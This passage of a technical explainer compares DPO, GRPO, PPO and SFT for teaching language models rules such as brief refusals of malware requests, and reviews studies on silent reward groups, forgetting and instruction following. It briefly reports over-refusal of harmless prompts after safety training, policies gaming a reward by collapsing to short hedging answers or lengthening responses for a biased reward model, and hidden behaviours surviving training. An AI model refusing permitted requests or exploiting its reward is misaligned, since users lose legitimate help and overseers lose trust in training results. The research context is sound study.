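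PPO can still learn when every response to a prompt gets the same reward, because its baseline comes from a network and needn't equal the mean of those rewards. But it has the same limit on exploration, since a policy that never writes a brief refusal can't be rewarded for one.

Groups in which every response succeeds are less worrying, because the policy already follows the rule, but they hide rare failures. If 1% of responses to malware requests contain working code, 92% of groups contain no such response, so the reward can't correct the failure there. For the same reason, reinforcement learning can fail to remove a hidden behaviour that the training prompts never trigger.

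Silent groups are common. Bay and Yearick applied the formula to 215,608 mathematics problems that Llama-3.1-8B had attempted 64 times each. With groups of eight, 44% would be silent. About 11% of the problems would produce silent groups at any group size, because the model had solved them in all 64 attempts or in none.

*Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization* (He, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports that the rate during training ranged from 28% for a 14-billion-parameter model to 45% for one with 0.5 billion. Across 245 configurations, the rate over the first 100 steps accounted for 62% of the variation in final accuracy. *Train Less, Learn More* (2026) reports a correlation of −0.86 between the share of problems with no correct response and relative performance. Neither result establishes a cause. The first study varied model size and problem difficulty, and a weak model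 on hard problems would have both many groups with identical rewards and low accuracy.

The groups that give no learning signal tend to be all-failure early in training on hard tasks and all-success later. *Faithful Mobile GUI Agents with Guided Advantage Estimator* (2026), which trains models to operate phone screens, found the most severe collapse where the mean reward was close to 1.

### Buying more samples

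The most direct remedy is to sample more responses. At an expression rate of 1%, a developer needs about 230 responses to have a 90% chance of seeing at least one example. *DAPO* (2025) instead discards every group whose responses all receive the same reward, and keeps drawing prompts until the batch is full. The policy still learns nothing from prompts on which it always fails. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) argues that this filtering steers training towards problems of medium difficulty, and instead gives hard prompts more samples.

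In a test by He and colleagues, DAPO's resampling required 1.8 times as many generated responses as GRPO and raised accuracy on a mathematics benchmark from 65.0% to 68.3%. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) found that resampling held accuracy back after about step 75.

### Supplying the behaviour by SFT

A first round of SFT can teach the policy a behaviour that the reward can then strengthen. Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, used PPO to train two 3-billion-parameter models, Qwen and Llama, on Countdown, a game of combining numbers to reach a target. Qwen reached about 60% accuracy and Llama about 30%. Qwen already tended to check its work and abandon failed attempts, which Llama mostly did not. After SFT on examples of these habits, written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama matched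 Qwen under the same reinforcement learning. Examples with wrong answers worked equally well, while placeholder text of the same length did not help, so Llama had been missing the habits themselves.

The drawback is that the policy also learns the accidental features of another writer's text. On-policy training removes those features only if the reward penalises them. Too much SFT also makes the policy's responses alike. *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) reports that, after excessive SFT, 85% of GRPO groups had no gradient at the worst point.

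### Instructions that later disappear

A developer can also put the rule in the prompt during training. If the instruction "refuse briefly and don't moralise" raises the expression rate from 1% to 30%, most groups will contain both responses that follow the rule and responses that don't. But users won't supply this instruction.

In *POPE*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) tried a version of this for mathematics by including the opening of a human-written solution in the prompt. Their model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, had solved fewer than half the problems in a standard training set when given 32 attempts at each. Rewarding the model for more random output didn't make the hard problems solvable and destabilised training. After training on a mixture of guided and unguided prompts, the model solved 10% more of the hard problems within 16 attempts, even without the guidance.

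That transfer isn't guaranteed. Agrawal, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Off-Context GRPO*, point out that training with guidance in the prompt optimises behaviour under that prompt, which is a different objective. In their experiments with models of 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, guided methods did worse than plain GRPO. Their correction samples with the guidance but updates the probability of each response without it, multiplying the advantage by the ratio

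$$\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(y \mid g(x))}$$

where $g(x)$ is the guided prompt (in practice the algorithm applies the ratio token by token). On a 7-billion-parameter model, this raised average mathematics scores by 3.9 points over GRPO.

The correction also brings back part of the original limit. If the behaviour appears 1% of the time without the instruction and 30% with it, the correction cuts the credit for a successful response to one thirtieth on average. If the policy gives the behaviour zero probability without the instruction, an exact correction gives successful responses no credit.

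In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), a model can fail to learn a behaviour as a general habit if every training prompt asks for it. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on answers written in Spanish and in capital letters, with the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" in every prompt. Without the instruction, the model almost never used Spanish, though it still often wrote in capitals. They argue that the instruction makes the Spanish unsurprising, so training does little to change the model's general habits. Training with a reward might act differently, but the result suggests that a developer should remove the instruction before computing the update, as deliberative alignment does in its SFT stage, or include many prompts without it.

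### Partial credit and easier prompts

A graded reward can separate responses that all fail. If a group contains seven pieces of working code and one lecture, a pass-or-fail rule gives all eight zero and so provides no training signal. The weighted reward from the earlier worked example gives −2.0 to each piece of code and 0.25 to the lecture. Standardising then turns the lecture's score into an advantage of +2.65, the same as a lone perfect refusal would have received, so training makes the policy moralise more. That may be a useful step away from malware, or the policy may keep lecturing if it never samples a brief refusal.

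Dividing by the standard deviation also amplifies noise when scores are nearly equal. If eight similar responses differ by only 0.01 because of noise in the judge, GRPO still gives them full-sized advantages. Graded rewards can also lose their variation during training. When Mohsin and colleagues trained against sycophancy without a minimum length, the policy converged on short, hedging answers whose scores barely differed. By step 400, the answers averaged fewer than 60 tokens. A round of SFT and a stronger KL penalty prevented this.

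Some forms of partial credit cannot help a model that never succeeds, because they are calculated from successful attempts. In *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, Prakash and Buvanesh (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to find paths through a network with ten branches, a task it never solved. They tried methods that score an intermediate step by whether attempts continuing from it succeed. No attempt succeeded, so the steps received no credit. A method that encourages varied responses also failed.

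Adding an equal number of smaller networks, with five branches, did enable the model to solve the original task. In mathematics, however, Qu and colleagues found that mixing in easier problems slowed progress on the hard ones. The kind of easy problem may explain the disagreement. When Prakash and Buvanesh also tried networks with only two branches, the model learned to explore two branches and stop, which was useless on the full task. For the malware rule, suitable easy prompts would be requests that the policy already sometimes refuses without a lecture.

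### Changing the advantage formula

He and colleagues restore a training signal to groups whose responses all score the same by adding invented rewards before computing the group's mean and standard deviation. If all eight responses score 0 and the algorithm adds one invented reward of 0.1, each real response gets an advantage of −0.35. If all eight score 1 and the invented reward is 0.5, each gets +0.35. The method reduced the share of groups with no signal to between 11% and 18% and raised average accuracy by about 4 to 6 points over GRPO in most of the models.

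Those gains are relative to GRPO, and sometimes both methods left the model worse than it was before training. On a school mathematics test, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 86.3% before training, 65.3% after GRPO and 69.7% with the invented rewards.

A formula can't supply a success that the policy hasn't sampled. Penalising eight failures equally lowers the probability of each without favouring any particular replacement. Because $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta$ averages to zero over the policy's responses, the average push towards success from such a penalty is roughly proportional to the success rate when that rate is low. At a rate of zero, only sampling noise remains. *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) instead amplifies rare correct responses on hard prompts, which still requires at least one correct response. *EP-GRPO* (2026) describes several further variants, including one that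 builds advantages from the policy's uncertainty about each token.

Safety training shows this limitation. In *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that every response was unsafe in half of their eight-response groups on harmful prompts. Three methods that calculate the reward or advantage differently had slightly higher average error than plain GRPO. Adding an SFT term on safe responses written in advance raised the share of safe responses during training from 24% to 50%, but it also raised refusals of harmless *XSTest* prompts from 10.2% to 14.4%. Further changes to the reward and KL penalty reduced those refusals to 1.2%.

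### What DPO can teach without a sample

DPO doesn't have this exploration problem, because the chosen response doesn't have to come from the policy. Suppose the policy gives a particular style of brief refusal a probability of one in a million. With groups of eight, on-policy training would sample it about once in 125,000 groups. If a preference pair has that refusal as its chosen response, DPO trains on it in every pass through the data, with the same initial weight as any other pair. A developer can also write pairs to train against a failure that occurs in only one in a thousand of the policy's responses.

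This advantage comes from who writes the responses, not from the DPO loss. Online DPO lacks it because the policy itself must produce both a passing and a failing response. GRPO gains a similar advantage when developers add written examples, as Chen and colleagues did.

The pair makes learning possible but doesn't ensure it. Raising a probability from one in a million to one half requires the log-probability to rise by about 13, and the DPO loss can fall without that rise, as it did for the route-finding model. So an SFT round on the chosen responses is as useful before DPO as before GRPO.

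The shared KL-regularised target also limits both methods. With β = 0.1 and a reward of 1 for following the rule and 0 otherwise, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of the behaviour by about 22,000. This raises the probability of a behaviour that starts at 1% to 99.6%, but one that starts at one in a million reaches only 2.2%. DPO can exceed this limit if its labels never conflict.

The case for on-policy training therefore depends on how often the model shows the behaviour before training. At a starting rate of 30%, the policy's samples include both successes and failures, and the reward acts on the mistakes the policy actually makes. Near zero, a developer has to introduce the behaviour another way, such as SFT on written examples. A comparison that skips this step will favour DPO, even if DPO would be the less faithful method from a higher starting rate. If only the on-policy run begins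 with SFT, the comparison will favour on-policy training, and some of the result will be due to the examples.

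## Whether fresh samples or the loss function makes the difference

Comparing online DPO with offline DPO shows the effect of fresh responses, and comparing it with GRPO shows the effect of the loss.

### Refreshing DPO's responses at different intervals

Lanchantin and colleagues made both comparisons, starting every run from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. For mathematics, they used problems with known answers from the NuminaMath collection, and a verifier checked each final answer. The refresh interval is the number of training steps between updates to the copy of the model that generates the responses. The scores are percentages of correct answers on three tests, averaged over 50 attempts at each problem.

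| Training | Refresh interval | Math500 | NuminaMath | AMC23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | – | 47.4 | 33.9 | 23.7 |
| Offline DPO | Never | 53.7 | 36.4 | 28.8 |
| Semi-online DPO | 100 steps | 58.9 | 39.3 | 35.1 |
| Semi-online DPO | 10 steps | 57.2 | 39.4 | 31.4 |
| Online DPO | 1 step | 58.7 | 39.6 | 32.9 |
| GRPO | 1 step | 58.1 | 38.8 | 33.6 |

Offline DPO achieved a little over half of online DPO's improvement on Math500. It clearly fell short on the first two tests, where the standard errors are at most 1.6 points. The last four rows are too close together to rank. With batches of 64, the copy of the model that generated the responses could fall up to 6,400 training items behind without measurable harm.

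For open-ended chat, the researchers used 1,000 prompts from WildChat, and a learned reward model provided the training reward. They tested the trained models on AlpacaEval, which measures how often a model beats a fixed competitor, adjusted for length, and on Arena-Hard, a similar test with harder prompts. GPT-4 judged the first set of scores below, and GPT-4o judged the second.

| Training | Refresh interval | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
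|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | – | 27.3 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | Never | 53.2 | 38.2 |
| Semi-online DPO | 10 steps | 81.6 | 43.0 |
| Semi-online DPO | 5 steps | 78.7 | 49.8 |
| Online DPO | 1 step | 83.1 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 1 step | 75.2 | 54.3 |

Offline DPO again got about half of the available improvement. Online DPO did better than GRPO on one test and worse on the other. Chat training became unstable with 100 steps between updates. Since 32 steps covered all 1,000 prompts, the policy would have gone through the same responses three times in that interval.

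The chat runs show the effect of fresh responses more clearly than the mathematics runs. In mathematics, the semi-online and online DPO runs also refreshed the reference model, while the offline run kept the original. Refreshing the reference model lets the policy drift much further in total, because the loss measures its change only from a recent version of itself. Online DPO needed this refreshing on mathematics, because with a fixed reference model its responses were prone to collapse to very short ones, and its reward fell. On chat, every DPO run kept the original reference model and used the same settings, so the rise from 53.2 to 83.1 came from the fresh responses.

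The comparison of losses is less exact, because GRPO used a KL coefficient of 0.001 and DPO used 0.1 on mathematics and 0.01 on chat. But two other changes to the loss also had no substantial effect on mathematics: pairing every correct response with every incorrect one, instead of picking one of each, and adding the GRPO loss to DPO's. The number of responses per problem mattered more. GRPO scored 58.1% on Math500 with eight and 55.7% with four, a larger difference than between GRPO and online DPO.

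Fresh responses also seem to have prevented some of the displacement that affects offline DPO. Lanchantin and colleagues found that adding an SFT term for the chosen response did not help in their online and semi-online mathematics runs. They attribute this to the chosen responses losing little probability even without the term.

As in Tang and colleagues' experiments, fresh samples didn't correct a flawed reward signal. On chat, responses grew longer during online and semi-online training because the reward model gave longer responses higher scores. The researchers had to adjust for length when they chose which version of each model to keep. Neither task involved a written rule about behaviour, so these scores measure ability more than faithfulness. Experiments on exact instructions resemble the malware rule more closely.

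### Why fresh samples should add no information

Experiments in 2024 had already shown an advantage for fresh samples, though most of them changed several things at once. In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained a 13-billion-parameter model with each method on five preference datasets. PPO's reward model learned from the same pairs that DPO used directly. PPO scored 0.7 points higher on average across their tests. It did better on coding (by 2.9 points), safety (2.3) and reasoning (1.3), but worse on truthfulness (2.5). The choice of dataset mattered far more, with DPO's average score ranging from 51.5 to 61.0 across 14 datasets.

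Tang and colleagues used the same loss for their online and offline runs, and concluded that feedback on a policy's own samples is valuable in itself. Tajwar, Singh and colleagues gave a more specific account in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (2024). As Swamy and colleagues summarise it, on-policy methods do better when the responses with the highest learned reward lie outside the preference data.

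Swamy and colleagues argue that any such advantage is puzzling. Suppose a developer fits a reward model to 1,000 pairs of malware refusals labelled by people. The policy then writes new refusals, and the reward model labels them. These labels derive from the original 1,000 pairs through the reward model, so they contain no further information about what people prefer, because processing data can't add information about its source (a theorem called the data processing inequality). The new refusals can't add any either, since they come from the policy's weights and chance.

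Like their theorem about DPO and RLHF, this argument doesn't extend to a verifier or to a judge with a written rule. In Lanchantin and colleagues' mathematics runs, the verifier compared each new solution from the policy with a known answer, which produced a new verdict. The puzzle concerns only methods that start from a fixed set of human preferences, where experiments keep showing an advantage that shouldn't exist in theory.

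### Six explanations for the gap

To study the gap, Swamy and colleagues trained Pythia models, a family of small open models, to summarise Reddit posts. They compared two sources of preference pairs, keeping the DPO loss, starting model and settings the same. The offline models trained on human preference pairs, whose summaries came from a variety of models. For the others, the policy wrote 25 summaries of each post, a reward model fitted to the same human pairs ranked them, and the best and worst formed a new pair. With GPT-4o as the judge, the models trained on these new pairs had a win rate about 10 to 12 percentage points higher. The difference stayed roughly constant when the researchers reduced the number of human pairs.

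Swamy and colleagues call the second arm online, but the policy wrote all its summaries before the round of training began. Lanchantin and colleagues would call this offline, because the version of the model that writes the summaries never changes during training. The gain of 10 to 12 points therefore shows the benefit of training on the starting model's own summaries, ranked by a reward model, instead of on other models' summaries with human labels.

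The researchers considered six explanations. The first is that on-policy samples are intrinsically valuable, which they doubted because it gives no mechanism. The second is that DPO fails to keep the policy near the reference model on responses outside the data, as in Xu and colleagues' three-response example. That may contribute, but both arms used the same loss and so shared this weakness.

A third possibility is that extra samples make the optimum easier to find even if they add no information, much as extra filled squares make a sudoku easier without changing its solution. In a test of this, nearly tripling the number of prompts for which the policy wrote summaries barely improved performance.

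The fourth explanation is that reward models make better use of varied data. To test it, the researchers replaced the human pairs with pairs written by the starting model and labelled by GPT-4o. One round with the reward model then did no better than offline DPO, which is unsurprising because both trained on summaries from the same model. But when the policy trained with offline DPO wrote new summaries and the reward model ranked them, another round of training improved the policy without any new labels from GPT-4o. This is good evidence that refreshing the responses helps, because the starting model had written the stored ones too.

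The fifth is that separate reward models generalise better to unfamiliar responses than DPO's implicit reward does, as Lin and colleagues had found. Swamy and colleagues found that separate reward models do better on familiar responses too. A separate reward model predicted held-out preferences more accurately than a reward built from token probabilities, and adding a reference model, as DPO does, lowered accuracy further. All three had learned from the same data, so the separate model's greater accuracy still needs explaining.

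Their preferred explanation is that checking is often easier than generating. A checker only has to detect whether a route through a maze reaches the exit without crossing a wall, while a policy that produces routes has to pick the right turn at every junction. If a simple reward model fits the preferences, a developer can train it on fewer examples, and the second stage of training only has to search policies that are optimal for some simple reward. DPO learns the policy directly, so it has to search all the policies the network can represent.

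When reward models picked the best of several summaries, those much smaller than the policy chose about as well as those of the same size, and much larger ones did no better. This is some evidence that checking summaries is easier than generating them. If that explains the gap, the gap should disappear when checking is as hard as generating, and the researchers constructed two such cases.

In one, the summaries were only two words long, which makes writing them nearly as simple as judging them. A round with the reward model improved on offline DPO by at most about 1 percentage point. In the other, the measure of quality was ROUGE-L, which roughly counts the words a summary shares, in order, with one particular human summary. A checker for this measure would need the human summary, and a model that has it can simply copy it out. The round with the reward model gave no improvement here. The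 policy hadn't reached its limit, because another pass of offline DPO improved it slightly.

Both results fit the explanation but don't rule out others. There are far fewer possible two-word summaries than longer ones, so stored pairs cover a larger share of them, and this better coverage could also explain the two-word result. The ROUGE-L pairs came from the policy's own samples, which removes one of the usual disadvantages of offline data.

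The explanation also can't account for Lanchantin and colleagues' results. Their offline and online DPO runs used the same checker, a verifier for mathematics and a reward model for chat, so both had whatever advantage a simple checker provides. Yet about half the improvement depended on refreshing the responses. A simpler explanation that fits these results better is that, as the policy improves, the stored responses no longer contain the mistakes it currently makes. If a policy has stopped lecturing users but has begun to pad its refusals with apologies, pairs that contrast brief refusals with lectures won't correct the padding. The success of semi-online training suggests that such changes are slow enough for occasional refreshes to capture them.

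### Fresh samples and forgetting

A faithful method should also leave the rest of the model's behaviour unchanged. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions and the use of software tools, with SFT or GRPO. They tested it on unrelated benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, instruction following and programming. Because a developer can usually trade new skill against old by changing the training settings, they trained dozens of models and compared the best trade-offs each method achieved. With GRPO, scores on the unrelated benchmarks hardly changed as the new skill improved. With SFT, they fell substantially, most sharply in the mathematics runs. The GRPO runs had no KL penalty to keep the model close to its starting point, so such a penalty can't explain the difference.

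Unlike SFT, GRPO trains on the policy's own responses and uses *negative examples*, which are responses that training makes less likely. To find out which difference matters, the researchers tried all four combinations on the chemistry task.

| | No negative examples | Negative examples |
|---|---|---|
| Policy's own responses | 1–0 Reinforce | GRPO |
| Responses collected in advance | SFT | SimPO |

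The 1–0 Reinforce method samples from the current policy and trains only on the correct responses. It preserved old abilities about as well as GRPO, while SimPO caused about as much forgetting as SFT. The amount of forgetting therefore depended on the source of the responses rather than the use of negative examples.

That result doesn't transfer directly to DPO. SimPO is a relative of DPO whose loss, in the form used here, is

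$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SimPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(\log\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \log\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x) - 1\big)\big]$$

The loss contains no reference model, so unlike DPO's loss it does not account for how far each response's probability has moved from its original value. This difference matters in an experiment about drift from the original model. The rejected responses also came from an external model, so the offline arm tested unfamiliar negative examples rather than the policy's own past mistakes.

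Shenfeld and colleagues explain forgetting by the KL divergence between the original and trained models on prompts from the new task. They average over the original model's responses, whereas the usual KL penalty averages over the trained model's. This divergence accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting across methods and settings in a small image-recognition task, and for 71% in their language models. Measures of how much the weights had changed accounted for only 34% to 58% in the image task.

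Their theory of why on-policy training moves the model less starts with sampling from a model, discarding the failures and keeping the successes in their original proportions. The resulting distribution has the smallest KL divergence from the original model of any distribution that always succeeds. Suppose a model follows the malware rule in 25% of its responses, with one common wording that accounts for 24.9% and a rare one that accounts for 0.1%. Keeping both in proportion gives a divergence of ln 4, or about 1.4. A model that always uses the rare wording follows the rule equally well, but its divergence is ln 1,000, or about 6.9. SFT on another writer's examples can require this kind of shift towards wording the model rarely uses. The researchers prove that, under certain conditions, policy gradient training with a pass-or-fail reward converges to the closest successful policy that the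 network can represent.

The researchers used the image task to test whether staying close to the original model matters independently of the training algorithm. The model had to label a picture of a digit as odd or even, and any even digit counted as a correct label for an even one, so many sets of labels were equally right. When the researchers calculated the correct labels closest to the original model's predictions and used them for SFT, the model forgot less than it did under reinforcement learning. SFT on the outputs of a model already trained by reinforcement learning matched that model's trade-off between learning the task and forgetting. Carefully chosen examples can therefore lead to a nearby solution, as fresh sampling does.

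### How fresh the samples need to be

In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) compared SFT and GRPO on four Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They trained each model separately on instruction following (IFEval), general knowledge (MMLU) and the number game Countdown, then measured accuracy on the other tasks, including mathematics and safety tests. In these results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, each cell gives the percentage-point gain on the trained task, then the average loss on the others. A negative loss is a slight improvement.

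| Trained task | SFT on a larger model's responses | REINFORCE | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 25.2 / 27.8 | 17.8 / 7.7 | 18.4 / 3.4 |
| MMLU | 11.1 / 38.5 | 8.6 / −0.1 | 14.6 / −0.2 |
| Countdown | 25.5 / 36.4 | 7.5 / −0.8 | 60.4 / −0.5 |

REINFORCE is a basic policy gradient method that uses the raw reward without a baseline. On Countdown, models trained with it learned much less than models trained with GRPO but forgot equally little, which suggests that GRPO's advantage formula helps with learning but does little to preserve other abilities. The balance of gains and losses was similar with and without GRPO's KL penalty, except for the Llama models on IFEval, so the penalty isn't the general reason that GRPO preserves those abilities.

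They then varied how often SFT received new examples, using two Qwen models and two tasks. When the starting model wrote all the examples and a program kept the correct ones, forgetting was severe. When the current model wrote a new set at the start of each pass through the data, accuracy on the trained task matched or exceeded that of ordinary SFT, with little or no forgetting. Lanchantin and colleagues also found that responses from the starting model alone weren't enough but periodic updates were. On-policy distillation, in which a teacher model grades the policy's own responses, also relies on fresh samples.

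According to the theory in *RL's Razor*, keeping only the starting model's correct responses should give the successful policy closest to that model. The failure of SFT on such responses therefore seems to conflict with the theory. However, the theory describes the ideal distribution, whereas SFT had at most five examples for each prompt. Repeated training on so few examples can make the policy reproduce their particular wording, which takes it further from the starting model than the ideal distribution is.

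Chen and colleagues also found a weaker link between KL divergence and forgetting, with a correlation of 0.52, which in a linear fit would account for about 27% of the variation. When they trained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on MMLU, SFT on its own responses lowered its performance on other tasks by 34.6 points, with a divergence of 39.3. SFT on a larger model's responses produced a larger divergence, 48.4, but a smaller drop of 28.9 points. GRPO had the smallest divergence and the smallest drop, so KL divergence separates GRPO from SFT better than it ranks the two kinds of SFT.

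Their simulation suggests that the benefit of fresh sampling depends on the starting policy. They represented old and new behaviour as two peaks in a probability distribution. If the policy already had a separate peak near the new behaviour, on-policy training shifted that peak and left the old one nearly intact. When the policy had only one peak, on-policy training caused slightly more forgetting than SFT. It also began to cause forgetting when the new behaviour was far from anything the policy already did.

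Real models can also lose abilities when trained on fresh samples. In Lanchantin and colleagues' experiments, online DPO on chat alone cut accuracy on Math500 from 47.4% to 35.0%. Online DPO on mathematics alone didn't harm chat, and training on both together raised Math500 to 57.3% while also improving chat. The chat run differed from the mathematics run in both its prompts and its signal, which came from a reward model biased towards long responses, so either could be responsible. This suggests that training for the malware rule should include ordinary requests and reward good answers to them.

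### Rankings that change with model size

The studies of forgetting provide little evidence about DPO. *RL's Razor* used SimPO instead, and *Retaining by Doing* tested no offline method that uses preference pairs. Two 2026 studies did include DPO, and their results complicate the case for fresh samples.

In *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, Li (2026) trained Qwen 2.5 models of four sizes on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, using the same code and a common learning rate for each method. The table gives accuracy at three of the sizes.

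| Training | 0.5 billion parameters | 1.5 billion | 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 19.6% | 31.2% | 75.8% |
| SFT | 34.0% | 54.4% | 76.4% |
| DPO | 34.0% | 49.1% | 83.9% |
| SimPO | 26.1% | 38.7% | 85.8% |
| GRPO | 32.5% | 58.0% | Not run |

GRPO was slightly behind DPO in the smallest model and 8.9 points ahead in the next. At 7 billion parameters, SimPO went from last place to first and SFT fell to last. Li didn't run GRPO on the two larger models, so this reversal is only among offline methods. It shows that predicting a large model's results from a small one's is risky, but not that the advantage of fresh samples disappears with size.

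The 7-billion-parameter runs also used LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed. At 3 billion parameters, LoRA and full training gave similar results, so LoRA is unlikely to explain the reversal. Formatting explains part of it, because the main score counted only answers in the expected format. At 7 billion parameters, more lenient marking raised SFT's accuracy by 3.9 points, while SimPO scored better under strict marking. At 3 billion, the starting model got 62.9% with lenient marking and 10.7% with strict marking. Some of the apparent difference in mathematical skill is therefore a difference in following a format, which still matters when the behaviour being trained is a rule about responses.

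Li also compared DPO with 19 variants of its loss in the 1.5-billion-parameter model, training each five times. After correction for the number of comparisons, none was significantly better than DPO, and only SimPO was significantly worse, by 11.5 points. SimPO's results are therefore a poor guide to DPO's at this size, which is another reason not to assume that DPO would forget as SimPO did in *RL's Razor*.

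Changes to the loss mattered for online training. In the smallest model, GRPO reached 32.5%, but a version that adjusts whole responses instead of individual tokens reached 19.9%, and a third version, which clipped most of its updates, fell to 0.15%. All three trained on fresh samples. Lanchantin and colleagues' near-tie between online DPO and GRPO therefore shows that two well-behaved losses can perform similarly, but not that every loss will.

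None of the methods did much damage to performance on other tasks. In the 1.5-billion-parameter model, every trained version for which Li gives results stayed within 0.3 points of the starting model's average on three general benchmarks, including the SFT version, which had gained 23 points on GSM8K. Gentler training may explain why Li did not find the large losses reported in *Retaining by Doing*. Li used a learning rate of one in a million, while Chen and colleagues used rates between 5 and 100 times higher. They also found that a lower rate reduced forgetting in SFT, but the model then failed to reach the same accuracy on the trained task. Li's three benchmarks are multiple-choice, so they could miss damage that appears only when a model writes at length.

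### An offline method that kept its accuracy

In *Weight-Space Geometry of Offline Reasoning Training*, Nikolich, Kiselev and colleagues (2026) compared how different training methods change a model's weights. They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on mathematics, using a stronger model's solutions for the offline methods and Qwen's own solutions for online GRPO. The model already solved 94.0% of GSM8K problems before this training, so the experiment mainly tested whether training damaged an existing ability.

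| Training | Who wrote the responses | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | – | 94.0% |
| SFT | Stronger model | 87.6% |
| Offline GRPO | Stronger model | 87.3% |
| DPO | Stronger model | 94.2% |
| Online GRPO | The policy | 93.7% |

The two GRPO rows support the case for fresh samples. Offline GRPO, which applies a similar group comparison to stored solutions, lost nearly 7 points, while the online version lost almost nothing. But DPO trained on the stronger model's solutions and kept its accuracy as well as online GRPO did, so using the policy's own responses isn't the only way to avoid this kind of damage.

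DPO changed the weights about a thirteenth as much as SFT did, and online GRPO about a tenth as much. Both also moved the weights in very different directions from SFT, whereas SFT and two variants of it that take account of correctness all moved them in almost the same direction. But direction is an uncertain guide to behaviour. Two SFT runs that differed only in their random seed also moved the weights in quite different directions, yet the researchers could blend the two sets of weights without any loss of performance.

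DPO's result may come from its smaller dataset and lower learning rate rather than its loss. It used about 1,800 pairs, while the other offline methods used about 75,000 solutions, and its learning rate was a tenth of theirs. In separate SFT runs, cutting the learning rate tenfold made the weight change about three times smaller, so the rate might explain part of the thirteenfold difference but probably not all of it. GSM8K is also close to the training material, so the experiment doesn't show whether DPO preserved unrelated abilities. Nikolich and colleagues report that DPO training diverged at higher learning rates, so a matched comparison would probably have to lower SFT's rate instead.

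## Direct comparisons on exact instructions and refusals

Instructions such as "use at most 20 sentences" test faithfulness more cleanly than mathematics problems do, because a program can check whether a response does exactly what the instruction requires. The same program can label responses for DPO or reward them in GRPO. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025) does both, so it is probably the most direct comparison of the two methods on a written rule.

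### The same constraints under DPO and GRPO

The researchers started from two versions of Tülu 3, an open model with 8 billion parameters. One had been trained with SFT only, and the other had been trained with SFT and then the DPO stage of the standard Tülu recipe. Each training prompt combined an ordinary request with up to five constraints, such as a word limit, a required keyword or a ban on capital letters. A short Python function checked each constraint.

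For DPO, five other models wrote the responses. Each chosen response satisfied every constraint and each rejected response broke at least one, which gave pairs for 31,751 prompts. For GRPO, the policy wrote its own responses to the same prompts, and the same functions supplied the reward.

Two tests measured the results. IFEval has 541 prompts and 25 kinds of constraint, all of which appeared in training, so it measures expression of the trained behaviour. IFBench has 300 prompts and 58 kinds of constraint that did not appear in training, so it measures transfer to new kinds of constraint.

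| Starting model | Further training | IFEval | IFBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| After SFT | DPO | 76.9% | 25.2% |
| After SFT | GRPO | 85.8% | 28.6% |
| After SFT and DPO | DPO | 79.7% | 29.3% |
| After SFT and DPO | GRPO | 89.7% | 30.6% |

GRPO beat DPO on IFEval by 9 points from the first starting model and 10 from the second, or about 48 and 54 prompts. On IFBench, it led by 3.4 and 1.3 points, or about ten and four prompts. IFBench has 300 prompts, so a score near 30% has a standard error of about 2.6 points, and neither IFBench gap is firm evidence. GRPO clearly taught the trained constraints better than DPO did, but it may have been no better at teaching the model to follow unfamiliar ones.

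The experiment holds the prompts and checking functions constant, but it changes both the loss and the source of the responses. The DPO pairs came entirely from other models, so they might not have contained the mistakes that Tülu makes.

The pairs also contained little about difficult combinations of constraints. The best of the five models satisfied every constraint in only 26% of its responses, and the weakest in 6%. The models tended to succeed on the same easy prompts and fail on the same hard ones, so a hard prompt often had no fully correct response to use as the chosen response. Of the cases the models got completely right, 54% had a single constraint and only 2% had five. GRPO used the same prompts, but its reward adds up the constraints a response satisfies, so a response that meets four out of five scores higher than one that meets three. Neither could be the chosen response in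 a DPO pair.

The DPO runs used β = 5, fifty times the original default. If the loss summed log-probabilities over the whole response, as the standard version does, this would have kept the policy very close to its starting point, because a pair has almost no weight left once the chosen response has become only about 2.2 times more likely relative to the rejected one. If the loss averaged over tokens instead, β = 5 would be much less restrictive. Comparing several values of β would show how much of the gap depends on this setting.

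Both methods scored higher when they started from the model already trained with DPO, and GRPO after DPO gave the highest score on each test. A developer can therefore use both, with preference pairs first and a rule-based reward afterwards. In the loudspeaker study, the reverse order also improved results, although one run lost valid formatting. Pyatkin and colleagues' comparison doesn't show that DPO is the best preparation, because the DPO-trained starting model had also received more training than the other.

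In further GRPO runs, IFEval scores depended on the range of numbers used in the training constraints. A model trained on a different range from the test's, such as limits of 20 to 40 sentences when the test used 1 to 20, scored consistently lower than one trained on the test's own range. Training on a wider range that included the test values worked as well as training on the test range, and often better. For the malware rule, this suggests varying the word limit in training instead of always asking for fewer than 20 words.

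### What the checking programs left out

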